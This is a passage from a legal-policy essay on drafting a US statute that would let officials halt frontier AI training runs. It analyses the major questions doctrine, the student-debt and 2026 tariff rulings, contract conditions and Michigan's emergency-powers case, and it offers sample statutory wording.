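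The Ninth Circuit's ruling had little effect. The government had announced in August 2022 that it would not enforce the mandate, according to SHRM's *Court Curbs Federal Contractor Vaccine Mandate*, and Mayer Brown (2023) found that the government was still not enforcing it after winning the case. The President rescinded the order in May 2023. That December the Ninth Circuit vacated its own opinion because nothing remained to decide, so the opinion is no longer binding. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the contractor mandate was lawful.

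### Where to put a halt power

A drafter has roughly three choices: use an agency whose mission already covers the danger, have Congress widen an agency's mission to cover it, or put conditions in federal contracts.

Judges are more likely to read ambiguous wording in favor of an agency whose mission fits the problem, as they did for the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Such an agency can also point to its past practice, and it already employs people who know the field. But the dangers of advanced AI cut across the usual fields. An agency that protects the electric grid could plausibly stop a model from controlling power stations, and one that polices consumer fraud could act against a deceptive chatbot. Neither has obvious authority to stop a training run because of what the finished model might be able to do. If Congress divided the power among several such agencies, a company could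 argue in each case that a different agency was responsible for the danger.

Congress can avoid that argument by widening one agency's mission in the statute itself:

> The Secretary is responsible for protecting the public from catastrophic harm caused by covered models, whether or not the same kind of harm has other causes. To prevent such harm, the Secretary may order a developer to suspend training of a covered model.

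The words "whether or not" are there because of the OSHA case. Cyberattacks and epidemics already threaten everyone, so without those words a company would say that the Secretary was regulating the hazards of daily life. The second sentence is there because of the contractor cases. A court might read a mission alone as a statement of purpose, and Grant's opinion shows how little power a court may find in such a statement.

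This approach has drawbacks. An agency with a new task has no record to cite and may lack expertise, and the majority in the OSHA case remarked that public health was outside OSHA's expertise. A broad mission also makes it easier to argue that Congress handed over too much discretion. But lack of precedent should matter less than it did for OSHA. Fifty years without a comparable rule suggested that OSHA lacked the power, and nobody could infer that from the first order under a year-old law. The express power to suspend training matters more than the mission, but the mission helps with cases the drafters did not foresee.

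Contract conditions have serious weaknesses as a way to impose a halt, even though companies agree to them in advance and the government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. They reach only companies that want federal business, and a company can give up that business to finish its training run. They also spread slowly. Biden's order applied to new and renewed contracts and only encouraged agencies to amend existing ones. A condition should also concern what the government is buying. An agency could reasonably require a model it uses to pass safety tests, but it would struggle to explain why buying an AI office assistant entitled it to stop work on an unrelated model.

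Conditions on federal grants to states must be unambiguous, related to the grant's purpose and not coercive. A clause about AI training in research grants to state universities would have to meet these requirements. Somin notes that the first Trump administration repeatedly lost in court when it used grant conditions to pressure cities that refused to help with deportations.

Contracts work better as a penalty for defying a halt order than as the source of the power to issue one. Congress has done this before. Grant pointed out that the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act bar the government from contracting with companies that have committed pollution crimes, and that a 2018 law lets agencies turn away suppliers with poor cybersecurity. A halt statute could borrow the idea in one sentence:

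> No federal agency may buy goods or services from a developer that is violating an order under this Act.

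## The major questions doctrine and how to satisfy it

Under the major questions doctrine, the government needs clear authorization from Congress before it can use a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court relied at least partly on the doctrine when it blocked the eviction moratorium and the employer vaccine rule. A company fighting an improvised AI halt would cite it early. Judges apply it in two steps.

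1. **Is the question major?** It is if the history and breadth of the claimed power, and its economic and political significance, give judges "reason to hesitate" before concluding that Congress meant to grant it.
2. **Did Congress clearly authorize the action?** If the question is major, a merely plausible reading of the statute is not enough. The government must point to "clear congressional authorization".

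### From tobacco to power plants

The phrase "economic and political significance" comes from *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to regulate tobacco, and its statute defined drugs to include articles, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine seems to fit those words. The Court still ruled against the FDA, which had repeatedly said that it had no power over tobacco.

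*Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) arose after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) read "air pollutant" to include greenhouse gases, which gave it power over millions of small sources, including shops, apartment buildings, schools and churches. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court expects Congress "to speak clearly" if it wants an agency to make decisions of such significance. He added that judges should be skeptical when an agency discovers a new power over much of the economy in an old statute.

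The argument did not always work. In 2007 the EPA claimed that it had no authority over greenhouse gases from cars, but the Court held that the plain words of the Clean Air Act gave it that authority. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court's "Major Questions" Doctrine* (2022) noted in May of that year that no majority opinion had ever used the term "major questions doctrine", but one did six weeks later.

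### *West Virginia v. EPA*

That case concerned the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 EPA rule on carbon dioxide from existing power plants. Section 111(d) of the Clean Air Act lets the EPA decide how much pollution such plants must cut, and the states then set the actual rules. The required cut has to reflect what plants can achieve with the "best system of emission reduction" that has been adequately demonstrated.

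Until 2015 the EPA had always chosen measures that made a plant itself run more cleanly. The official summary in Justia's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) describes three parts of the EPA's 2015 plan, and only one, burning coal more efficiently, did this. The other two shifted production from coal to gas, and from both to renewables such as wind and solar. The EPA projected that coal's share of the country's electricity could fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030. No existing coal plant could meet the plan's limits without producing less, investing in cleaner generation or buying emission credits.

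The plan never took effect. The Supreme Court stayed it in 2016, and in 2019 the EPA repealed it under a new administration, reasoning that such a large power required a clearer statute. A court of appeals then threw out the repeal. By the time the dispute reached the Supreme Court, the country had met the plan's emissions goals, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Unpacking West Virginia v. EPA and Its Impact on Health Policy*. The government asked the Justices not to decide the case, but they did so because the EPA had not promised to avoid the same approach in the future.

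On June 30, 2022, six Justices held that the EPA had no authority for the plan. Chief Justice Roberts had several reasons for treating the question as major:

- **Novelty.** The EPA had found a sweeping new power in a rarely used section that Congress had written to fill gaps.
- **Breadth.** The government argued that the EPA could not order a shift that was exorbitantly costly or threatened the reliability of the grid. Roberts thought this only showed how much power the EPA was claiming, since it alone would weigh all the considerations in national energy policy.
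- **Expertise.** The EPA had admitted that transmitting, distributing and storing electricity were outside its traditional expertise.
- **Rejected bills.** Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected a cap-and-trade program for carbon, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. The plan would have let the EPA create one anyway.

At the second step, Roberts reasoned that the word "system" could describe almost anything and, without context, was "an empty vessel". He allowed that the plan might be a sensible answer to "the crisis of the day", as the Environmental Law Reporter's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* quotes him. But as Faegre Drinker (2022) summarizes the ruling, a decision that large belongs to Congress, or to an agency acting under a clear delegation from Congress. A halt statute is therefore possible, because the majority accepted that Congress can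 delegate even a very large decision if it does so clearly.

### What the doctrine adds

Judges ordinarily look for the best reading of a statute. Justice Kavanaugh pointed out in the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff case that the major questions doctrine matters only when the government would win under that approach. If the statute's general words don't cover the action, the government loses anyway. The doctrine is therefore mainly a risk for officials who have a good argument from the text.

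Unlike the major questions doctrine, *Chevron* deference favored agencies. Under the 1984 *Chevron* ruling, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. Before 2024, an agency that persuaded a judge that its halt order did not raise a major question could hope for deference on its reading of the statute. Now it has to show that its reading is the best one even if the question is minor.

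Courts use the major questions doctrine to decide whether Congress gave a power away, and the nondelegation doctrine to decide whether it set enough limits for the grant to be constitutional. A statute can pass the first test and fail the second. If Congress let a cabinet secretary "halt any computation in the United States for any reason", the grant would be clear, but a court might still strike it down because it sets no limits.

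### Gorsuch, Barrett and Kagan

The Justices disagree about why the doctrine exists, and the answer affects how clear a statute has to be.

Justice Gorsuch regards the major questions doctrine as a rule that protects the separation of powers. The Constitution gives all federal lawmaking power to Congress, so he thinks judges should demand clear words before they accept that Congress has delegated a major part of it. He expects officials to exploit loose wording, and notes that once a court has found a power in a statute, Congress can hardly take it back, because the President can veto the repeal. Zoldan (2023) also reads the rulings of 2022 and 2023 as creating a clear-statement rule, although the majority in *West Virginia* avoided that term.

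Gorsuch traces the idea to old rules about people who act for others. In 1786, English judges ruled that a company of knife makers had unlawfully seized a member's forks. Parliament had given the company broad power to regulate its members, but had not expressly allowed it to confiscate their goods. In 1841, another English court held that the manager of a mine could not borrow money on the owner's credit without express authority, even in a sudden emergency.

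Justice Barrett thinks the doctrine is part of the ordinary way of reading a law. In the 2023 student debt case, she imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the kids have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days and a night in a hotel. That fits the literal instruction, but most people would say she had gone beyond what the parent meant. The answer might have been different if the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter. Barrett expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself, so she is skeptical when an official claims that general wording grants the power to make one. But if the Constitution lets Congress grant a power, she asked in the tariff case, "who are we to get in the way?" She doesn't think judges should reject the most natural reading of a law in favor of a worse one.

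Gorsuch replied that the words alone favor the babysitter, since children do enjoy rollercoasters. He thinks she loses because she is using someone else's authority, and that the other parent might be free to take the children on the same trip. He concluded that Barrett was applying his rule under another name. Barrett answered that she had never claimed common sense alone could explain all the cases, and that they might disagree only about how much clarity to require. She reads him as wanting Congress to speak precisely about any major power it gives away, while she would accept less obvious clues.

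Gorsuch's version of the doctrine explains the older cases better. For example, the Court held that the FDA's statute excluded nicotine, which doesn't seem to be its most natural reading. Barrett's version is easier to reconcile with a judge's duty to apply the law Congress wrote.

Justice Kagan rejects the doctrine because she thinks the Court has used it to override the best reading of statutes. In her *West Virginia* dissent, she argued that Congress often chooses broad words on purpose because its members know that they cannot foresee every problem and that agencies have more expertise. In the tariff case, she voted against the President without using the doctrine, relying on the wording, its place in the statute and a "modicum of common sense" about how Congress delegates power. Gorsuch said that this looked remarkably like the doctrine and urged its critics to give it a second look.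 Kagan replied that she was not a convert.

Their disagreement can affect how cases are decided. Kagan's method led her to vote for the government in the eviction, vaccine, power plant and student debt cases. She might uphold a halt order under general wording that Gorsuch would find too vague.

Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied the major questions doctrine to Trump's tariffs. *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (King, Farah and Clark, 2026) first attributed this to the whole Court and was later corrected. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented because they thought the statute clearly authorized the tariffs and the doctrine did not apply to foreign affairs, but Kavanaugh called himself a strong proponent of the doctrine. An order to stop a training run in Texas would be a domestic matter, so six of the nine Justices would probably be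 willing to apply the doctrine to it.

### No measure, and a bias toward inaction

Critics complain that nobody can tell in advance what counts as major. In the tariff case, Roberts compared the sums at stake in four disputes: billions of dollars in compliance costs for the Clean Power Plan, nearly $50 billion for the eviction moratorium, $430 billion for student debt, and trillions for the tariffs. He did not name a minimum. The Cato Institute's *West Virginia v. EPA* faults him for doing too little statutory analysis in 2022 and giving lower courts little guidance.

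Opponents of much smaller measures quickly tried the argument. Thirteen days after the ruling, the environmental group Beyond Nuclear told an appeals court in its *FRAP 28(j) Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2022) that a license to store nuclear waste raised a major question. *The New Nondelegation*, a *Texas Law Review* article, observes that the Court meant the doctrine for "extraordinary cases" but increasingly relies on it.

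Adler (2024) defends the doctrine without relying on a fixed threshold. Because agencies hold only delegated power, the paper argues, an agency must make a stronger showing when it claims a more expansive or unusual power. The principle is reasonable, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide whether to issue an order and cannot predict how much proof judges will want.

Critics also say the doctrine favors inaction. If Congress is deadlocked and agencies may not use old laws against new problems, nobody acts. Officials can cite the doctrine as a reason to do less, as the EPA did when it repealed the Clean Power Plan. Leske (2026) argues that the doctrine transfers lawmaking power to the courts. *The Major Questions Doctrine*, in the *California Law Review*, contends that the Court's reasons for it do not withstand scrutiny.

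Defenders reply that the doctrine returns decisions to Congress. Capozzi (2026) writes that it gives Congress, not agencies, the primary role in settling pressing policy questions. Gorsuch calls it "pro-Congress" and argues that laws tend to last when they need broad support to pass. The tariff case also weakens the suspicion that conservative judges use the doctrine only against Democratic presidents.

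Still, the critics are right that the doctrine is lopsided. Judges require clear authorization from Congress when the government acts, but nobody has to justify the government's failure to act. This does the most damage in an emergency for which Congress has passed no law. Judges cannot supply a halt statute, but Congress can prevent the damage by passing one in advance.

### Would an AI halt be major?

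Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* warns that the doctrine could obstruct any action on AI by Congress or the agencies. The warning is fair for improvised orders but exaggerated for Congress, which can satisfy the doctrine by writing the law clearly.

An improvised, industry-wide order to halt work on frontier AI (the most capable models) would almost certainly raise a major question. The leading developers spend billions of dollars on computing, many other businesses depend on their models, and the public debate is intense. The government would probably also be using an old law in a new way.

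Failed bills could weaken the legal case for a halt order. If Congress voted down the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could cite that vote in court, just as Roberts cited Congress's rejection of cap-and-trade programs.

Judges look at the power an official claims, not only at how the official first uses it. The government might stop one company's training run for two weeks and argue that this was not major, but the company would object if the same reading of the statute also allowed an indefinite halt across the industry. A limit in the statute would help more than a promise of restraint, which did not help the EPA. For example, an agency that licenses nuclear plants could order them to disconnect an AI system from their controls, and the claimed power would stay small because the law covers only nuclear plants.

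A drafter should assume that a power to halt frontier training raises a major question, and concentrate on authorizing it clearly. Opponents may invoke the doctrine before a bill passes. The technology industry group NetChoice used it against draft federal privacy legislation in *Privacy Bill Draft May Violate "Major Questions Doctrine"*.

### What wording would be clear enough

Congress does not have to use any particular word. Gorsuch wrote that "tariff," "duty," "tax on imported goods" or any equally clear phrase would have sufficed in the emergency statute used to justify the tariffs. By the same logic, "suspend training" or "stop a training run" would probably suffice for an AI halt, while "regulate AI development" or "ensure that AI is safe" would not. Kavanaugh is more flexible, and points out that the Court allowed the vaccine rule for health workers under a statute that never mentioned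 vaccines. But a drafter cannot know which Justices will decide the case, so the drafter should write for the strictest of them.

A power to license AI training would not be a safe substitute for an express power to halt it. Gorsuch cites an 1857 Alabama case about a town whose charter let it license liquor sellers. The town charged $1,000 for a license, and the court held that the fee amounted to a ban, which the charter did not expressly allow. An agency with power to license AI training might face the same objection if it refused every application.

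The statute should also state how many companies one order may cover. Power to stop "a developer" could leave doubt about whether the Secretary may stop the whole industry at once. If the agency later stretched the definition of a covered model from a few giant models to ordinary business software, the agency would look like the EPA trying to regulate shops and churches. If Congress wants the agency to update the definition, it should say so and limit the changes.

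**Findings.** Congress can record that it knew how large the power was. For Barrett, such a finding would be useful context. It should also help with Gorsuch, who noted that clear-statement rules keep Congress from legislating on sensitive subjects by accident. A finding cannot replace the grant of power itself, but the two could appear together:

> The Secretary may order one, several or all developers to suspend training of covered models. Congress finds that such an order may stop work throughout the industry and cost billions of dollars, and intends the Secretary to have this power.

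Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson also consults committee reports, so a report explaining the clause might help win her vote. Other Justices give such reports little or no weight.

Another reason to give the halt its own subsection is that Roberts distrusted a power the EPA had found in a gap-filling provision. Limits on the power also help, because Roberts observed that when Congress had given presidents power over tariffs, it had done so explicitly and with strict limits. A halt power with limits will therefore look more like something Congress intended.

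The agency's conduct after the law passes also matters. Judges give some weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted early and kept. Lack of use can count against a claimed power. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) draws a strategy for challengers from the tariff ruling, which is to build a record showing that the claimed power is unprecedented. This is a problem for a halt power, which might go unused for decades because no emergency required it. Kavanaugh objected that an emergency power should not be "use-it-or-lose-it", but he was in dissent. An agency could reduce the risk by publishing its reading of the statute in the first year and holding regular exercises in which it drafts a halt order.

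## Why emergency statutes failed to support debt cancellation and tariffs

An official who lacks clear authorization may still argue that judges should read emergency laws broadly, because nobody can foresee every emergency. The Biden administration made this argument to defend its cancellation of student debt, and the Trump administration made it to defend tariffs. In each case, a declared national emergency was in force and the statute expressly applied to national emergencies. Both administrations lost in the Supreme Court because the statutes did not provide for the remedies they had chosen.

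### The HEROES Act and student debt

Congress passed the Higher Education Relief Opportunities for Students Act, or HEROES Act, in 2003, during the Iraq War. The act lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" any statutory or regulatory provision on federal student loans if he considers this necessary because of a war, other military operation or national emergency, according to Justia's *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). The changes must serve to keep borrowers from ending up worse off on their loans because of the emergency.

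Before the pandemic, Education Secretaries used the HEROES Act for small, mostly procedural changes. They let borrowers file fewer tax forms, extended deadlines and accepted spoken instead of written consent. In March 2020 the Education Department went much further and suspended payments and interest on all student loans held by the government. Congress ordered that pause to continue through September, and the Trump and Biden administrations then extended it under the act.

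In August 2022 the Biden administration announced that it would also cancel up to $10,000 of debt for each borrower with an income under $125,000, or up to $20,000 for those who had received Pell Grants, which go to students from poorer families. SCOTUSblog put the number of eligible borrowers at 43 million, and the debt to be canceled totaled about $430 billion. Congress had already listed the cases in which the Secretary could cancel or reduce a loan. The list covered some public servants and borrowers who had died, become permanently disabled, gone bankrupt or been harmed by their school's misconduct or closure. The Secretary claimed to be waiving and modifying these provisions to cover almost everyone under the income limit.

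Six states sued, but they had trouble showing standing because canceling a debt costs the Treasury money and does not by itself injure a state. Missouri pointed to MOHELA, a nonprofit corporation it had created to service student loans, which stood to lose about $44 million a year in fees. Chief Justice Roberts accepted this as an injury to Missouri because the state controls MOHELA and the plan would harm MOHELA's public work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates Student Loan Cancellation Policy Under the HEROES Act*, Justice Kagan replied that only MOHELA could sue. She reasoned that it is a separate legal body that can bring its own lawsuits, and that neither it nor Missouri is liable for the other's debts or entitled to the other's revenue.

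Kagan's objection to Missouri's standing was a good one, since Missouri kept its finances separate from MOHELA's but still claimed MOHELA's loss as its own. If the government had won one more argument about standing, the Court might never have ruled on the HEROES Act. A company under a halt order would not have this difficulty, because it would be suing over its own loss.

### The ruling in *Biden v. Nebraska*

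An appeals court blocked the debt cancellation plan in November 2022, before the government canceled any debt under it. On June 30, 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against the plan 6–3. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the majority opinion, joined by Justices Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett.

Roberts's first argument was about the words "waive" and "modify" in the statute. To "modify" a provision, he reasoned, is to change it modestly, and the Secretary had turned a short list of special cases into relief for nearly every borrower. Earlier Secretaries had used the power to "waive" to lift a particular requirement, such as filing a written request. Lifting a single requirement would not have cancelled these borrowers' debts, so the Secretary had to write new rules about who qualified and for how much. Roberts concluded that this was neither waiving nor modifying, even when he considered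 the two powers together.

The government replied that the act existed to let the Secretary respond to unforeseen emergencies. Roberts answered that the question was who had the authority to act, not whether action was needed.

Chief Justice Roberts added that the major questions doctrine led to the same result. Shugerman (2023) counts *Biden v. Nebraska* as only the second majority opinion to use the doctrine's name. Justice Barrett joined the opinion in full but wrote separately that the doctrine reinforced the conclusion and was not necessary to it. A future administration therefore could not save the plan just by persuading her that the question was minor.

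Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, dissented in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). She described the HEROES Act as a law that authorized relief for borrowers "when a national emergency struck." In her view, Congress had deliberately given the Secretary a broad power because it could not know what the next emergency would require. She read "waive" and "modify" together as covering everything from a small adjustment of a provision to its complete removal. The act also told the Secretary to publish the terms that would replace the old ones, which suggests that Congress expected him to write new terms. Frost Brown Todd's *Student Loan Relief Denied in 6-3 Decision by the Supreme Court* reports that she found the text sufficient by itself. But she thought the Secretary could use the power only in an emergency, and only to keep borrowers from becoming worse off because of it.

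The dispute over the statute's wording was closer than the vote suggests, because it would be odd if the Secretary could abolish a condition for cancellation or adjust it slightly, but could do nothing in between. Justice Kagan's argument from the statute's purpose was weaker, because a law can be meant to help borrowers in an emergency and still leave the largest kinds of help to Congress.

The government could end the payment pause and collect the debt, but cancellation was permanent. That difference matters for AI because a halt statute that lets an official "suspend or modify" a training run would probably not let the official order a company to delete a finished model. If Congress wants officials to have that power, the statute should name it.

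### The tariffs and the words of IEEPA

The statute in the tariff case was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Before using it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. He may then investigate various dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and block them during the investigation. He may also direct, compel, regulate, prevent, prohibit, void or nullify these dealings, which include importing such property.

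In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit. He used the drug emergency to impose tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China, and the deficit emergency to impose tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of countries. He changed the rates often. Within about a week he raised the deficit tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% and then to 125%, which brought the total on most of them to 145%.

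Small businesses and states won in the lower courts, but the tariffs stayed in effect because those courts put their rulings on hold until the Supreme Court could decide, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. By the time the Supreme Court ruled on February 20, 2026, importers had paid billions of dollars. Justice Kavanaugh expected the refunds to be a "mess". An AI company that won after a year under an unlawful halt order would be even harder to compensate, because a court could not restore the lost time.

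The Justices divided into three groups of three:

| Justices | Does IEEPA authorize tariffs? | Does the major questions doctrine apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Yes, with no exception for emergency statutes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson | No | No need for it, because ordinary reading settles the case |
| Thomas, Alito, Kavanaugh | Yes | No, because this is foreign affairs; and the statute is clear enough anyway |

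Six justices held that IEEPA authorizes no tariffs, but Roberts's passage on the major questions doctrine had only three votes. The Congressional Research Service notes that this passage is not binding precedent.

The part of Roberts's opinion that all six justices in the majority joined rests on the statute's wording. IEEPA lists many specific powers, but tariffs and duties are not among them. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart. Roberts thought "regulate" did not normally include taxing, and a tariff is a tax on imports. The government conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of securities but not tax it. It could not name another statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax.

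The majority also argued that "regulate" in IEEPA does not include taxing. The statute covers "importation or exportation", and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so if "regulate" included taxing, the statute would authorize unconstitutional taxes on exports.

The Supreme Court also looked at the verbs that appear alongside "regulate" in IEEPA. The statute has nine verbs in all. Each lets the President penalize foreigners or control Americans who trade with them, but none authorizes raising revenue. Kagan noted in her separate opinion that the nine verbs and eleven kinds of dealing combine into 99 possible actions, and that the 98 besides "regulate importation" have nothing to do with raising money. On her reading, "regulate importation" still allows many measures, such as quotas or quarantine rules.

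### Tariff laws with caps

Congress had also passed other laws that plainly do authorize tariffs, and these come with limits. Roberts cited several of them, including:

- A 1930 law allows tariffs of up to 50% on countries that put American trade at a disadvantage.
- A 1974 law allows a surcharge of up to 15%, for up to 150 days, to deal with serious balance-of-payments deficits.
- Another part of the 1974 law allows tariffs of up to 50% to protect an injured industry. A federal commission must first investigate, hold public hearings and report, and the tariffs must start coming down after a year.

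Kagan argued that if IEEPA also authorized tariffs, a President could escape all these limits by identifying a foreign threat, and could then put a 100% tariff on every foreign product with no end date. She found it hard to believe that Congress had written such careful limits and then made them optional with the word "regulate".

Kavanaugh thought this misunderstood the purpose of emergency statutes. They let the President use a familiar power faster, so they have fewer preconditions than ordinary laws. IEEPA also has limits, including a list of exceptions, reports to Congress and a one-year default limit on emergencies. He is right that an emergency power with all the procedures of an ordinary one would be useless. That could explain why Congress left hearings out of IEEPA, but not why it would have left out any mention of tariffs.

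He had better arguments from history. In 1971 President Nixon put a 10% tariff on most imports. When importers sued, the government defended the tariff under IEEPA's predecessor, which also let the President "regulate" importation, and an appeals court upheld it in 1975. Two years later Congress used the same words in IEEPA. The majority answered that one limited ruling by a specialized lower court had not given the words a settled meaning. That is a reasonable rule for judges, but members of Congress in 1977 could easily have thought the point was settled. Anyone drafting a halt statute should write the holding of a favorable case into the text rather than assume judges will read it in.

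In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld fees on imported oil under a law that lets the President "adjust" imports. In the tariff case, the majority distinguished that law because it lets the President take whatever action he "deems necessary" to adjust imports, and because the preceding subsection mentions import duties. General words are therefore safer when a nearby provision shows that Congress had the remedy in mind. In a halt statute, a requirement to report to Congress on "each order suspending training" would help show this, though the statute would still have to grant the power itself.

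Kavanaugh objected that the majority's reading let the President ban all imports from China but not charge a $1 tariff on them. Roberts replied that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises revenue. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, so the size of the tariff does not matter. By the same logic, a power to suspend training would probably include a power to limit the computing used for it, since a limit is a lesser restriction of the same kind. It would probably not include a power to charge developers a fee for each hour of computing.

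### Whether emergencies are an exception

In the tariff case, the government asked the Court to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine. Roberts, joined on this point only by Gorsuch and Barrett, considered the request almost identical to the argument about the HEROES Act's "whole point" from the debt cancellation case. He thought judges had more reason to insist on clear wording in emergency statutes, because emergencies are easy to declare and hard to end. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. The government claimed that courts could not review a declaration, and in practice Congress would need a veto-proof majority to end one.

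The 2023 ruling strengthens the basis for denying an emergency exception, which may seem weak with only three votes. Six Justices joined the opinion that refused to let the HEROES Act's emergency purpose expand its text, and all six are still on the Court. Even Kavanaugh argued in 2026 for a foreign affairs exception, not a general emergency one.

In 2023 Kagan read "waive or modify" broadly enough to cover debt cancellation. She still voted against the tariffs, because she did not think any ordinary meaning of "regulate" included taxing. Gorsuch accused her of reading similar statutes differently. A better explanation is probably that "waive" can describe canceling a debt, while "regulate" does not describe taxing. Either way, her votes suggest that a broad emergency purpose can help justify a measure that the statute's words already cover, but cannot authorize one that they don't.

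The government could argue that both rulings apply only to actions involving public money, but that would probably not save a halt order. The argument has some basis. Roberts wrote that the need for clear authorization had "particular force" in the tariff case because it involved Congress's power of the purse, and canceling $430 billion of debt involves public money too. An order to stop a training run raises no revenue and spends little. But the Supreme Court also blocked the eviction moratorium and the employer vaccine rule, which did not raise taxes or cancel debts.

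### Could a halt rely on national security?

Kavanaugh's exception for foreign affairs looks more promising for an AI halt. He argued that Congress usually wants to give the President flexibility in dealing with other countries, so judges should read foreign affairs statutes as written, without demanding extra clarity. He wrote that the Supreme Court had never before applied the major questions doctrine to such a statute.

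He relied on two earlier cases. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized the President to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. In 2004 the Court held that this allowed the military to detain an American citizen who had fought with the Taliban, even though the law did not mention detention. In 1981 the Court let the President suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages, although it admitted that no statute specifically authorized this.

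Gorsuch answered that in both cases the President had some constitutional power of his own, as commander in chief or in making agreements with other governments. He would relax the doctrine only when the President has such power. He asked whether a climate or pandemic rule would count as foreign affairs if a foreign purpose were enough. Kavanaugh thought Gorsuch's test would be chaotic because nobody has clearly defined which powers the President holds independently.

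Whether the major questions doctrine applies to foreign affairs remains open. By Kavanaugh's count, six Justices would not apply it there: the three dissenters and the three who do not accept the doctrine at all. That count is encouraging for a government that wants to stop a foreign military from running a stolen model, or to keep a company from sending a model's weights abroad, because such orders directly concern another country.

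An order to an American company to stop training a model in Texas is much harder to fit into the exception. The government might argue that the finished model could help a foreign enemy attack the United States. But Kavanaugh called IEEPA a foreign affairs statute because it deals expressly with foreign threats and foreign property, and he stressed that tariffs do not apply to goods made in America. A general law on computing or product safety would have neither feature. The government's best precedent is the detention case, in which the military held a citizen on American soil, but he had fought for an enemy and Congress had authorized the use of force. The steel seizure case favors the company, because Truman lost even though he needed the steel for a war already under way.

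The government also could not count on all three dissenters, because Thomas might well vote against a domestic halt that Kavanaugh would allow. Thomas joined Kavanaugh's opinion but also wrote his own, in which he argued that Congress may freely delegate power over foreign trade. But in his view, Congress cannot delegate the power to make rules that deprive people of life, liberty or property, even in clear words, and he gives the regulation of trade between states as an example.

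Even if a national security argument succeeded, it would only remove the requirement that the statute be extra clear. The government would still have to show that an ordinary reading of the statute authorizes its action, and Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson rejected the tariffs on that reading.

### A general power or named remedies

A drafter can give an official a general power to respond to an AI emergency, or name the responses one by one. The general version might read:

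> During a national emergency, the President may take any action necessary to regulate artificial intelligence.

Its advantage is that it seems to cover whatever happens. But "regulate" failed to support tariffs, and "necessary" did not save the eviction moratorium. The version with named remedies is longer:

> During an emergency under this Act, the Secretary may order a developer to:
> (1) suspend training of a covered model for up to 90 days;
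> (2) reduce the computing power used for that training by up to half, for up to 180 days; or
> (3) delay release of a covered model for up to 90 days.

The numbers are only examples, but it matters that each remedy has a name and a maximum, as in the tariff laws with caps. A court would have little doubt that Congress meant to allow a suspension of training, because Congress would have no reason to set a maximum for a power it had not granted.

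Kagan's point about unforeseen emergencies is the best objection to this approach, but it has less force for remedies than for causes. Congress cannot predict whether the next AI emergency will involve a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a system that resists its operators. In each case, the government would want to do much the same few things: stop the training, stop the system from running and keep the model from spreading. The drafter can therefore describe the danger fairly broadly and still specify the response exactly.

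Caps can also be set too low. If the danger lasts longer than 90 days and the statute allows no renewal, the government will be tempted to continue the halt under a more general law. The tariff ruling suggests that judges would resist, because they would not want one vague word in a general law to override the limits in a specific statute. Drafters should therefore set the caps for the worst emergency the law is meant to handle, even though lower caps would make the bill easier to pass.

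## Limiting discretion, and the Michigan ruling against delegated emergency power

If a halt statute names its remedies and caps each one but lets an official use them whenever she likes, a court might strike it down under the nondelegation doctrine, even if its wording is clear. The Michigan Supreme Court used this doctrine in October 2020 to strike down an emergency law that Governor Gretchen Whitmer had relied on for her COVID-19 orders.

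### Two emergency acts in Michigan

Whitmer declared an emergency on March 10, 2020, and relied on two laws. The Emergency Management Act of 1976 required a governor to end a declared emergency after 28 days unless both houses of the legislature approved an extension. The Emergency Powers of the Governor Act of 1945, which the legislature passed after riots in Detroit, let the governor issue "reasonable" orders that she "considers necessary to protect life and property" or to bring the emergency under control. It set no time limit, so the orders lasted until she declared the emergency over.

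Whitmer asked the legislature to extend the emergency under the 1976 act by 70 days, but it agreed to extend it only to April 30. On that day she ended the emergency under the 1976 act and immediately declared a new one for the same reasons. She also kept the emergency under the 1945 act. Three health care providers and a patient waiting for a knee replacement sued in federal court, which asked the Michigan Supreme Court to settle the questions of state law.

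They answered on October 2 in the Michigan Supreme Court's *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* (2020). The votes on the two acts were very different:

- **The 1976 act.** All seven justices held that Whitmer had no power under it after April 30, because redeclaring the same emergency would make the 28-day limit meaningless.
- **The 1945 act.** Four justices held that it violated the state constitution, and three would have upheld it.

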